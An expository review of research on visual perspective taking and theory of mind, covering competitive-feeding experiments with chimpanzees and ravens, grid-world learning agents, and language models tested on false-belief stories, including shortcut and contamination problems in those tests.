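Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli then tested a behaviour rule they call peripheral feeding. Subordinate chimpanzees are used to losing food in the open and may prefer to feed near walls and other structures. If so, they should prefer food beside a barrier even when the barrier doesn't hide it from the rival. If they care about what the rival sees, they should have this preference only when the barrier hides the food. The researchers used four arrangements and, for each of 20 pairs, recorded which food the subordinate reached for first more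 often.

| Barrier | Food near the barrier | Food in the open | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, hiding the food from the rival | 9 pairs | 5 | 6 |
| Opaque, hiding half of it | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Transparent | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Opaque, turned sideways and hiding nothing | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The preference for food near the barrier was about as common when the barrier hid nothing as when it hid the food completely. This counts against perspective taking, but it does not strongly support peripheral feeding either, because the preferences were weak and mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with three of the arrangements. In a final test with one piece of food, the subordinates took an average of 74 seconds to move it when it was hidden and 80 seconds when it was in the open, which was not a significant difference.

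The failure to find a preference doesn't show that chimpanzees lack the ability. Only six of the animals acted as subordinates, and in one experiment they reached for food before the rival came in on only about half the trials. The room was also smaller than in the 2000 study, and the two pieces of food were closer together. On the other hand, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli recorded the choices on video and had a second person check them, whereas in the 2000 study the two experimenters simply agreed on which way the chimpanzee was heading.

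Braeuer, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, again found that subordinates preferred the hidden food, but only in some spatial arrangements. They suggest that space affects how intense the competition is, and that in some arrangements an animal can do well without considering what its rival sees. This could explain the conflicting results, but it also makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers specify in advance which arrangements should produce the preference.

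Results from other species show why the control barriers matter. Krachun and colleagues (2009) report that capuchin monkeys in the same test gave no sign of recognizing what dominants could see. Common marmosets preferred the hidden food but showed no understanding that an opaque barrier blocks a rival's view. So a preference for hidden food is not enough to show perspective taking.

### Hidden routes to food

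In the feeding contests, the experimenter decided what the rival could see. *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006) tested whether chimpanzees would stay out of a competitor's sight. A man sat in a transparent booth with a dish of food on either side. Eight chimpanzees could walk round to either side and reach in, but he usually pulled a dish away if he could see a chimpanzee approaching it. The table shows how often they chose the side where they were harder for him to see.

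| Arrangement | Approaches on the less visible side |
|---|---|
| He turned his face and chest towards one dish | 81% |
| He turned his face to one dish and his chest to the other | 67% |
| An opaque panel covered one window, and the other was clear | 71% |
| Two opaque panels covered one side, and the other was clear | 80% |
| A solid panel covered one side, and a split panel with a gap covered the other | 77% |

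The chimpanzees usually hid on their first attempt in each arrangement, and did not hide more often as the tests went on. The result for the single opaque panel was not significant for the group, partly because two chimpanzees avoided the panel even when nobody was in the booth.

On about 15% of trials in the first two tests, chimpanzees moved away from the food before circling back to it out of the man's sight. They never did this when he had left the room, or when panels already hid the start of their approach. Hare and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees were trying to keep the man from noticing that they were hiding their approach.

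A simpler rule would be to take a route on which the competitor's face is out of view. The split panel tested this rule. A chimpanzee could avoid seeing the man's face on either side, but only the solid panel kept him from seeing the chimpanzee. The rule predicts no preference, but the chimpanzees chose the solid panel 77% of the time. The rule also can't explain their choices when the man's face and chest pointed in different directions, because his face was visible from both sides.

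### Any cue can feed a rule

These experiments rule out particular behaviour rules, but a critic can always propose another. Any animal that works out what a rival sees must start from something it can observe, such as the direction of the rival's head or an open door. There are then two possible accounts of what happens next:

- observable cue → avoid the food
- observable cue → "the rival sees the food" → avoid the food

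Both accounts predict the same behaviour whenever the cue is present. An experimenter can change what the rival sees only by changing a cue, and that change can also trigger the rule. Philosophers call this the logical problem. In an influential 2007 paper, Derek Penn and Povinelli argued on similar grounds that existing experiments gave no evidence of theory of mind in animals. Povinelli and Vonk had already argued in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003) that chimpanzees form concepts about regularities in behaviour, and that adding mental states to the account explains nothing more.

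For the 2000 contest, the rule might be "avoid food the rival is facing". The misinformed condition requires a more complicated rule, such as "avoid food that is still where this particular rival last faced it". For the man in the booth, the rule could be "approach where something solid stands between you and his eyes". This last rule is close to the line-of-sight calculation for Level 1. An animal that could apply it to any agent, object and barrier would be doing much of what Level 1 perspective taking requires.

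Penn and Povinelli proposed a feeding contest with several stages. The animal would first learn how a rival behaves in some arrangements, and the researchers would then test it in new ones where the cues it had learned no longer indicated the right choice. An animal relying on those cues should fail at first, while one that represented what the rival had seen should choose correctly straight away. In *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021) adapted competitive feeding for artificial agents in a grid world. They also warn that it is easy to design a test of theory of mind that an agent can pass using simple perceptual cues.

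Defenders of perspective taking object that critics invent a new rule for each result. A commentary in the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"* calls this a fatal flaw, because critics could devise a rule to fit almost any data. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, add that there is rarely concrete evidence that the animals have had the experiences needed to learn the rule. This is a good reason to distrust a rule proposed only after the results are known, but it doesn't apply to the peripheral feeding rule, which made testable predictions, some of which failed.

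The psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested deciding between the accounts by looking for a single internal state that connects many cues with many responses. Suppose an animal recognizes four signs that a rival is watching and responds to each in the same three ways. With separate rules, it needs 4 × 3 = 12 links. If all the signs lead to one internal state that produces all the responses, it needs only 4 + 3 = 7. A fifth sign would then need only one new link to produce all three responses, so researchers can test whether an animal that learns a new sign responds to it in all three ways. The state would not have to mean "the rival sees it", because a state that meant "this food is at risk" could have the same effects.

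### Goggles and screens

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, reviewed the evidence sceptically and proposed a test based on the animal's own experience. The animal wears two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque. The pairs look different, but it is impossible to tell from the outside which one can be seen through. The animal then meets people wearing the goggles. It has never watched anyone else use them, so it can't have learned how their wearers behave. If it treats wearers of the two pairs differently, it must be drawing on what it could see when it wore each pair.

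Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks ran a version with infants, using blindfolds. Some infants experienced an opaque blindfold, and others a trick one they could see through. An experimenter then put on a blindfold and turned towards an object. As Karg and colleagues (2015) summarize, infants who had experienced the opaque blindfold followed her gaze less often. In a later study by Atsushi Senju and colleagues, 18-month-olds watched an actor put on a blindfold before a toy disappeared. Only those who had worn the opaque version expected her to look for the toy where it had been.

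Chimpanzees have had mixed results. They begged no more from a person in a see-through visor than from one in an opaque visor, and they followed a person's gaze no more often when the mask was see-through. But when 19 chimpanzees took part in a feeding contest run by Karg and colleagues, they preferred to try to steal food from behind an opaque screen rather than from behind a similar-looking one that they had seen through before. This fits the idea that chimpanzees do better when they compete. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs failed a related test.

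Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined this method with the false-belief films. They tested 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. For about five minutes, 23 of them saw an experimenter move objects behind an opaque cloth barrier, while the other 24 saw the same with a barrier that was translucent up close. The two looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which an actor saw someone hide an object in one of two boxes and went behind the barrier. While he was there, the object moved to the other box and then left the scene. When he came back and reached between the boxes, the researchers measured where the apes looked:

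score = (time on the first box − time on the other box) / (time on both boxes)

A positive score means that an ape looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object. The comparison covered 30 apes, because the formula gives no score for an ape that looked at neither box. Scores were significantly higher in the opaque group than in the see-through group (p = 0.033), and only the opaque group favoured the box where the actor had last seen the object. However, the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. The evidence therefore depends on a modest difference on one of the two measures, and results from looking measures of this kind have often failed to replicate with infants.

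The result can't be due to anything in the film, which was the same for all the apes, or to a rule they had learned by watching others use the barrier. Heyes had raised further objections to the infant study, including that infants who had learned that the blindfold was see-through might have been less distracted by it and paid more attention to the toy. Kano and colleagues used unfamiliar cloth and had the same experimenter make the same movements for both groups of apes. They found no difference in how much the two groups looked at the barrier or at the object's movements.

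The apes could still be following a behaviour rule if they use their experience only to classify the barrier. An ape that learns that this cloth hides things might apply a rule it already has about walls, such as "someone behind a wall searches where the object was before". It could then predict the search without imagining what the actor sees. To rule this out, researchers would need a case in which no familiar barrier is similar enough for the ape to borrow a rule.

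### A peephole for ravens

Ravens hide food from other ravens, which often steal it. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, used this habit to remove the rival's gaze from the test. They gave a raven food in one of two neighbouring rooms. When the window covers between the rooms were open and other ravens were watching, the bird hid its food quickly and seldom went back to improve the hiding places. When the covers were closed, it took longer and went back more often, even though it could still hear the other birds.

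1. Each raven learned to look through a small peephole in a window cover, and used it to watch a person hide cheese next door. It then went in and found the cheese.
2. The researchers put the raven in the first room with food, closed the window covers and opened one peephole.
3. The other room was empty, but a hidden loudspeaker played recorded raven sounds.

The nine ravens that completed the test hid their food more quickly than when the windows were simply closed, and went back to improve their hiding places less often. They had no rival's gaze to follow and had never seen another raven use the peephole. The sounds alone can't explain the change, because the ravens also heard other birds when the windows were closed. The peephole was one new sign that produced two familiar responses at once, as Whiten's suggestion predicts.

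Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, think the study raises the question of whether animals use their own experience to simulate other minds instead of reasoning from a theory about them. But a raven might treat an open peephole as a small window and behave as it does whenever a window is open and it hears other birds. The ravens' hiding times did not differ significantly between the peephole and open-window conditions (p = 0.08), but with only nine birds the test could easily have missed a real difference.

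The ravens also showed no sign of working out which part of the room was visible through the peephole. They hid an average of 2.78 pieces of food where it could not be seen through the hole and 1.78 pieces where it could, but the difference was not significant. A bird that worked out what was visible through the hole would have had good reason to use the hidden area. At most, the ravens seem to have understood that someone could see through the hole, but not which places they could see.

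## Competitive-feeding tests for learning agents

Researchers can choose everything an artificial agent is trained on, whereas they don't know everything a chimpanzee has learned before an experiment. They can leave some situations out of training, test whether the agent copes with them, and examine its network afterwards.

### A feeding contest on a grid

Labash and colleagues turned the chimpanzees' contest into a small computer game. A subordinate, a dominant and one piece of food appear on a grid, and a neural network moves the subordinate one square at a time. The dominant learns nothing. It matters only because its position and direction determine whether it sees the food. The network learns from these rewards:

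- +1000 for eating food that the dominant doesn't see
- −1000 for eating food that the dominant sees
- −0.1 for every time step

A round ends when the subordinate eats the food or after 100 steps, so leaving the food alone costs 10 points.

The subordinate always starts in the leftmost column, facing east, while the dominant and the food start on random squares within a five-by-five area. Both agents have a 180-degree field of view and there are no obstacles, so the line-of-sight calculation is very short. A dominant facing north sees the food unless the food is further south, and a dominant facing east sees the food unless the food is further west. The subordinate has to combine the dominant's position and direction with the food's position. It also has to remember the result, because it may lose sight of the dominant or the food when it turns.

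The network is small, with one layer that detects local patterns on the map, two layers of 32 units and a memory layer of 128 cells. It gives each possible action a score, called a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + [A(s, a) − max A(s, a′)]

V(s) is the network's estimate of how good the current situation *s* is, and A(s, a) is its estimate of the advantage of action *a*. The part in brackets is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. The agent took the action with the highest score, except when it acted at random to explore. The share of random actions fell from 100% at the start of training to 10% by the last quarter. Each agent trained for 20 million steps.

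### Which coding works best

Labash and colleagues compared egocentric coding (relative to the agent's own body) with allocentric coding (on a fixed map) for both vision and action. The egocentric actions are moving forward, backward, left or right, and the allocentric ones are moving north, south, east or west. Both sets include standing still.

The researchers first tested the visibility judgement alone. They removed the memory layer, showed the network the starting position and used the correct answers to train it to judge whether the dominant saw the food. With allocentric vision, it was over 90% accurate after four passes through the training examples and almost perfect after 20. With egocentric vision, it reached only about 83% after 20 passes.

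This fits the idea that a fixed map makes perspective taking easier, but the comparison gave the allocentric network an advantage. With 25 squares for the dominant, 24 left for the food and four directions, there are 2,400 arrangements. On a fixed map, each arrangement looks the same whichever row the subordinate starts in. The researchers held back a fifth of the starting positions for testing. If they chose these at random, the allocentric network had seen nearly every arrangement in training, with the subordinate in another row, and could have memorized the answers. In egocentric coding, the dominant and the food appear in a different part of the input when the starting row changes, so memorizing helps less.

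When the agents had to learn the whole task from rewards, the fully egocentric agent did best. It took the food in 93.4% of safe trials and avoided it in 99.3% of unsafe ones. The fully allocentric agent scored 78.5% and 95.9%, and the agent with allocentric vision and egocentric actions did about as well. The agent with egocentric vision and allocentric actions took the food in only 32.6% of safe trials. The scores on safe trials are more informative, because an agent that never moved would avoid all the unsafe food.

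The difference comes from having to walk to the food. The fully egocentric agent can choose a move from the food's position in its view, moving forward if the food is ahead. An agent with egocentric vision and allocentric actions also sees the food ahead, but it has to choose a compass direction and is not given its own heading. In principle it could keep track of its heading, because it starts facing east and each move turns it in the direction of travel, but it did not learn to do this reliably. A fully allocentric agent has to find both itself and the food on the map and compare their positions. Labash and colleagues attribute the allocentric agents' difficulty to this kind of extra processing.

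The subordinate could always see the food at the start. Labash and colleagues compare this to walking towards a building one can already see, where a map would probably complicate the task. Egocentric coding may have less of an advantage when the food is out of sight.

### "Level 0" perspective taking

Labash and colleagues then trained linear probes on each layer of the networks to predict whether the dominant saw the food. The probes did this reliably for three of the four kinds of agent. Their accuracy rose through the layers up to about the memory layer, then fell slightly towards the output. These agents' networks therefore contained the information, although a probe can't show that an agent used it.

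The researchers write that their agents probably used simpler cues instead of reconstructing the dominant's view, since only one fact about that view affected the reward. The chimpanzees had to deal with barriers, but the agents' world had no obstacles, so the rule "leave food that is on the side the dominant faces" always gave the right answer. The agents' choices therefore can't show whether they learned this rule or something more general.

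The agents also had a lot of practice. Training ran for 20 million steps in rounds of at most 100 steps, which makes at least 200,000 rounds. The egocentric game has only 26,400 starting positions, so the agent met each one more than seven times on average. The final test used all of these positions, so the 93.4% shows how well the agent had learned this particular game and is only weak evidence of how it would do in a new one.

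For these reasons, Labash and colleagues call the result "level 0" perspective taking, which they define as "achieving perspective taking level 1 behavior after extensive training". Children and chimpanzees pass Level 1 tests without being trained on them, although adult chimpanzees have had years of practice competing for food outside the test room. The label describes how an agent acquired its behavior, not how it works out the answer. To go beyond level 0, an agent would have to succeed in situations that were not in its training.

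### Standoff

Joel Michelson and his colleagues built a feeding contest called Standoff to test this. *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (2022) describes the contest's design, which follows the stages that Penn and Povinelli proposed for animals. The learner first finds food alone, then competes with a rival that has complete information about where everything is, and finally meets rivals that have missed something. The rival is a program that records where it last saw each treat and goes for the best one it has recorded.

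The test uses five boxes and two treats, one large and one small. A treat is visible only briefly, while it goes into a box or moves to another one. An opaque wall sometimes blocks the rival's view of these events, but the learner sees them all. Both then choose a box without seeing what the other does. The rival starts closer to the boxes, so it wins if they choose the same one.

The hardest trials include one in which the rival makes a double mistake. The boxes are numbered here for convenience.

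| Event | Can the rival see it? | Box 2 | Box 4 | What the rival believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The large treat goes into box 2 | No | large | empty | It knows of no treat |
| 2. The small treat goes into box 4 | Yes | large | small | The only treat is the small one, in box 4 |
| 3. The two treats swap places | No | small | large | The only treat is the small one, in box 4 |

The rival goes to box 4, where it thinks the small treat is, and gets the large one by accident, so the learner should choose the small treat in box 2. A learner with the rule "take the large treat if the rival has never seen it" would go to box 4 and get nothing. To choose correctly, the learner has to work out where the rival thinks the small treat is and compare that with where the large one actually is.

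*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) varies what moves, when it moves and when the wall is in place, which produces 296 different orders of events. With all the possible boxes and timings, these make 47,040 trials. The paper sorts the trials by whether a rival is present and by what the rival believes about each treat. The rival may know where a treat is, have a false belief about it or not know it exists. This gives nine combinations of beliefs, and 18 conditions when the trials without a rival are included.

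The learner was a neural network with a memory layer and no special parts for representing other agents. The researchers used supervised training, giving it the correct box for each trial instead of rewarding its actions. It did not have to move, so it avoided the navigation problems that affected Labash and colleagues' agents.

### Rivals with unfamiliar beliefs

The networks were at least 97% accurate on the conditions they had trained on, even when they trained on all 18. To test generalization, Michelson and colleagues trained other networks on only some of the conditions. One group trained on every trial without a rival, plus the trials with a rival that knew where both treats were, which matches the first two stages of Penn and Povinelli's plan. These networks did not perform well with any rival that was ignorant or mistaken about something.

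Networks trained on part of the data were nearly perfect in new conditions where the correct treat was the same size as in training, and did badly in the others. Networks that had met only fully informed rivals would show this pattern if they had learned the rule "take the large treat when alone and the small one when there is a rival". That rule fits all of their training, because a fully informed rival always takes the large treat, so nothing they had seen could have taught them that the wall matters. Their failure shows that they had no general idea of seeing and knowing to fall back on, which is unsurprising for networks that started with no prior training.

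In some trials, as in the double mistake, the rival doesn't know about the large treat and is wrong about the small one. These trials were difficult for all the networks that had not trained on them. The rival heads for the best treat by accident in 34.5% of these trials, compared with 20% or less in the other conditions.

Some of the failures do not concern perspective taking. The researchers also trained some networks on just one condition each, and most of those trained without a rival did badly on other trials without a rival. The right choice without a rival is always the large treat, so these networks must have had trouble tracking the treats through unfamiliar sequences of events. A low score in a condition with a mistaken rival could have the same cause.

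Michelson and colleagues also checked whether the networks shared a difficulty with chimpanzees, which had trouble when a rival knew about one piece of food but not the other. If such mixed states were harder to learn, networks trained on them should do better on rivals in the same state about both treats than networks trained on those rivals do on mixed states. Instead, transfer to the mixed states was better by an average of 10.2 percentage points, though the difference varied widely between pairs of conditions.

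### Separate modules for self and rival

When a single network gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether the error was about the treats, the rival's view or the rival's choice. *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) divides the learner into modules to separate these errors. One chain of modules works out what the learner perceives and believes. A second does the same for the rival and predicts which box the rival will choose. The learner's decision module then combines the learner's beliefs with that prediction.

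The design comes from simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by using their own mental processes as a model. The main competing view is that children build a theory of how minds work and test it against what people do. Simulation theory suggests that an agent could use the same processes twice, once with its own information and once with the other agent's.

The system was right on every trial when every module used hand-written rules. The researchers then replaced one module at a time with random output.

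| Module with random output | Result |
|---|---|
| The learner's own decision | 20% correct, the same as guessing among five boxes |
| The learner's own belief, or where the treats are | At or near guessing |
| Whether the wall blocks the rival's view, or the rival's belief or decision | Perfect without a rival, but not with one |
| Whether a rival is present | About half correct with a fully informed rival |

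Replacing the output about the rival's view with random output reduced performance most when the rival had a false belief or another complicated state of knowledge. The replacements confirm that the system needs each part, as its design would suggest, but they are more useful for showing which errors matter in which trials.

Next, the researchers replaced hand-written modules with small neural networks, which had to learn their job from the correct final choice of box. Nobody told a module what the rival saw or believed. They trained these networks on three sets of trials, each including the one before:

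1. trials without a rival
2. trials with a fully informed rival
3. trials with a rival that has missed the large treat, or both treats, and has seen no swaps

They then tested the modules on the remaining trials, which include all those with false beliefs. The networks that processed the learner's own perception did almost perfectly on these, even after training without a rival. The module for the learner's own beliefs was less reliable, at 88%. For the rival, the modules for treat location and belief handled the new trials only after training on the third set.

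The module for detecting whether the rival's view was blocked performed worst. With it, the system was correct on only 40% to 52% of the new trials. Yet the hand-written version of this module only checks whether the wall is at a particular place on the map, which is easier than most of what the other modules do.

Michelson and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry between learning about oneself and learning about others, and conclude that taking the other's visual perspective is a central difficulty. The training offers a simpler explanation for at least part of it. The learner sees every event, and every trial depends on what it perceives, so the modules for its own perception always get useful feedback. The wall doesn't affect the right answer when there is no rival, and a module that always answers "the rival can see" would make no mistakes when the rival is fully informed. Only the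 third set requires the module to account for the wall, and it has to learn this from the final choice of box. The asymmetry may therefore reflect what the trials reward as much as the difficulty of taking another's perspective.

### Sharing parameters between self and rival

If the learner's own modules generalize better, it seems natural to reuse them for the rival. Michelson and colleagues tried this by giving matching modules the same parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. They compared three versions:

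- In the split version, the modules for self and rival learned separately.
- In the shared version, one set of parameters served both, and learned from both.
- In the detached version, one set served both, but learned only from the learner's own experience.

Neither kind of sharing improved the modules for locating treats or forming beliefs. The shared version helped slightly with decisions and when all the modules learned at once. No version did consistently well on the unfamiliar trials.

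One reason is that the learner's experience differs from the rival's. The learner sees every event, so it never forms outdated beliefs, and a copy of its belief module has had no training on them. The researchers tried to fix this by hiding some of the learner's observations at random, up to half of them by the middle of training. This resembles letting infants wear a blindfold before they watch someone else wear one. Hiding observations improved the module for locating treats compared with plain sharing, but gave no consistent benefit elsewhere and often made the training trials harder to learn.

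The decision modules also perform different functions. The rival goes for the best treat it knows about, while the learner has to avoid the treat the rival chooses. A single network used for both has to learn when to behave in each way.

These results count against sharing parameters as a complete solution, but they are weaker evidence against simulation theory. The modules were very simple networks with no memory, and Michelson and colleagues think other types may be better at reasoning about sequences. Their short abstract, *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (2025), adds role swapping with the opponent as another way to give the learner experience of uncertainty. Their 2022 design paper mentions a possible parallel in western scrub-jays. Jays that have stolen food are more likely to move their own hidden food after a competitor has watched them,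 although models without theory of mind can also explain this.

Engineers can build simulation into an agent instead of training the agent to learn it. *BeliefNest* (2025) describes a system that builds a separate simulated world for each agent's beliefs. In its version of the Sally-Anne test, the observer creates a copy of the world as Sally believes it to be, and GPT-4o plans how Sally would get a diamond from a chest in that copy. If Sally saw Anne move the diamond, the copy has it in the new place. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) gave agents separate representations of their own and others' beliefs. These agents collided less and duplicated less work than agents without separate representations. In both systems, the designers supplied the separation between one agent's beliefs and another's, which Michelson and colleagues' networks had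 to learn to use.

### Rivals and partners in richer worlds

Some newer agents trained by reward face walls and limited vision. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, had two agents compete for several pieces of food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each agent sees only the area around it and can't see through walls. The learner has an extra module that uses what the learner has observed to predict where the rival is heading. After each training round, the place where the rival found food serves as the correct answer for the module's predictions at the steps leading up to it.

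On a map with seven scattered pieces of food, two equally good players would average 3.5 each. With vision limited to two squares, the learner with the module averaged 3.33 against the rival it had trained with, while an ordinary learner averaged about 2.7. When the researchers blanked out the prediction after training, the score fell to 2.23, so the agent had relied on it. Blanking also gives the network an input that never occurred in training, which may explain some of the drop.

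The advantage carried over to a rival that the learner had not trained against, at 0.3 to 0.5 pieces of food in the settings where training was reliable. This is modest generalization, because the module's earlier training had included that type of rival. The advantage nearly disappeared against a rival that sees the whole map and heads for the food nearest the learner. Petran and Edelkamp argue that predicting such a rival's target adds little, because the target depends on what the learner is doing. They did only three training runs per setting, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

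The module predicts the rival's goal from its movements. The rivals act on what they have seen, so a module that tracked their views could make better predictions, but the experiments don't test whether this module tracks them. Other recent work has a similar gap. For example, *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to infer which two blocks a person in a grid world wants to put together.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found that a network can learn to represent another agent's abilities without a special module. Their agents made soup with a partner in a simulated kitchen and received rewards only for the soup. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup, and the agent could choose its partner's job. Linear probes could read the partner's speeds from the network's memory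 with increasing accuracy as a round went on. The probes were much less accurate when the agent could not choose the partner's job. The agents also worked well with partners whose combinations of speeds were new to them.

This result concerns ability rather than viewpoint, but it suggests why Labash and colleagues' agents learned so little about the dominant agent. Their reward depended on only one yes-or-no fact about what it could see. An agent that had to use many facts about what another agent sees might learn a fuller representation, though none of these studies has shown this for vision.

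Two studies from October 2026 use general-purpose models in richer settings. In *ToM2Vec* (2026), an agent watches two players in a kitchen with cupboards, sees one of them move the ingredients, and then has to recognize a false belief. It scored 0.74 before training and 0.88 after, so it already had most of this ability. *AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek, a game that depends on who can see whom. In an earlier OpenAI study, agents trained by reward received information about objects directly, and took about 25 million rounds to start building shelters and about 100 million to start using ramps. The new agents see only pictures from their own position and write down what they learn between rounds. They start with broad knowledge of objects and space, so learning speed can't be compared directly between the two studies.

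### Rewarding language models for correct beliefs

Generalization has also been tested in language models. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on stories about who knows what, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on the FANToM conversations rose from 27% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, a set of stories left out of training, the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% before training.

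Their results on Hi-ToM, a set of questions about nested beliefs, suggest what went wrong. For example, a question might be where Ana thinks Ben thinks Cleo thinks an object is. The researchers trained the model on questions with up to three levels of nesting.

| | One level | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with written reasoning | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| After training | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

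A model that worked through the beliefs one by one should score lower on questions with four levels of belief than on questions with one. After training, this model scored highest on the longest questions, which it had not been trained on.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a rule that explains this. The answer is almost always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. This rule alone is 99% accurate on questions with three or four levels. They found such shortcuts in four of the eight sets of stories, conversations and videos they examined: the three that Sarangi and Salam used for training, and the ToMi stories.

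Training on a dataset with shortcuts can make a model worse on others. When Zhong and colleagues trained a model of the same size on one of these datasets, its score on that dataset rose from 62% to about 95%, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%. They then used the four datasets without shortcuts. On OpenToM, the untrained model scored 46%. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 83%, and rewarding correct answers that followed written reasoning raised it to 89%. The second method also generalized better to datasets the model had not trained on.

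The training material in Sarangi and Salam's study rewarded a shortcut, so their result doesn't show that models of this size are unable to learn the skill. Michelson and colleagues' networks could also succeed with a shortcut when every rival they met was fully informed. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts to be a particular problem for questions that only require tracking events, and less of one for questions about intentions. Competitive feeding only requires tracking events, so an agent's training needs to include enough different orders of events that simple rules fail.

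## What a passed or failed test shows

A shortcut in the training stories let Sarangi and Salam's model answer the longest questions without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. An agent can pass a test in several other ways that don't involve perspective taking, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to that ability.

### Passing without the ability

A language model's training data may have included the test. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a public collection that includes one of the six tests the paper uses.

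Developers can also update a model after it fails a test. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, call this "training away". Suppose a program multiplies by looking up answers in a table, and its makers add the right answer each time it fails. Its score rises, but it still can't multiply numbers that aren't in the table. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that no longer change, ideally ones that anyone can download.

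Even with new items, a model may recognize the type of test. In a study from *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 read about a girl who leaves her violin in one of four containers and whose sister moves it to another. It had to predict how people would answer when asked where the girl will look. GPT-5 cited research findings in 46% to 62% of its reasoning traces, such as 80% to 90% of people choosing the original container. It predicted that 80% to 85% would choose it, but only 59% to 71% did, probably because the published studies typically use two containers. Recalling research was a sensible way to predict people's answers, but a model that knows the classic result this well could also use it when asked directly where the girl will look.

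General knowledge can also produce a correct answer. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. If the two rooms were swapped, a model relying on this association would still predict the kitchen and be wrong.

### Altered stories

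Researchers can check for such rules by changing a familiar story so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-old children. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside the bag. When GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

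Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered this story and another, in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Each change should make the usual answer wrong.

| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes her | 97% |
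| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The model's answers also depended on small details of the prompt. With the transparent bag, it favoured "popcorn" when completing a sentence about what Sam was delighted to have found. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate" for this sentence too, apparently because the prompt contained an extra space.

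Ullman argues that one telling failure can outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply. Failures therefore deserve close attention, but a person who can multiply may also get 213 × 261 wrong without pen and paper, so the failure needs an explanation before it can count as evidence that the ability is missing.

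Shapira and colleagues expanded Ullman's changes into a test with 183 questions. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of questions correctly on the original stories about a moved object, and 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on them instead of in them. An older model, text-davinci-002, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these last two changes, respectively. GPT-4 was better than the older model at the familiar story but worse at some altered ones, which would happen if it had learned to answer that the character is mistaken. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training text encourages this, because people seldom write about someone who believes the obvious truth.

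*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out what models were missing. The models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognizes what is inside. These errors occur in the step from seeing to knowing, so they don't show that a model can't keep track of a belief it has already inferred.

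### Newer models on altered stories

Ullman's stories are public, so newer models may have trained on them. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new stories based on the same changes. A model got full marks for a correct answer with a correct explanation, and half marks if it corrected itself when asked for its reasons. The table gives scores averaged over the two questions about each story.

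| Change | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box, misleading label | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Road sign, driver can't read | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Friend has said what is in the box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| He filled and labelled the box himself | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
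| Object moved between transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Object moved from on top of one thing to another | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phone call about the move | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

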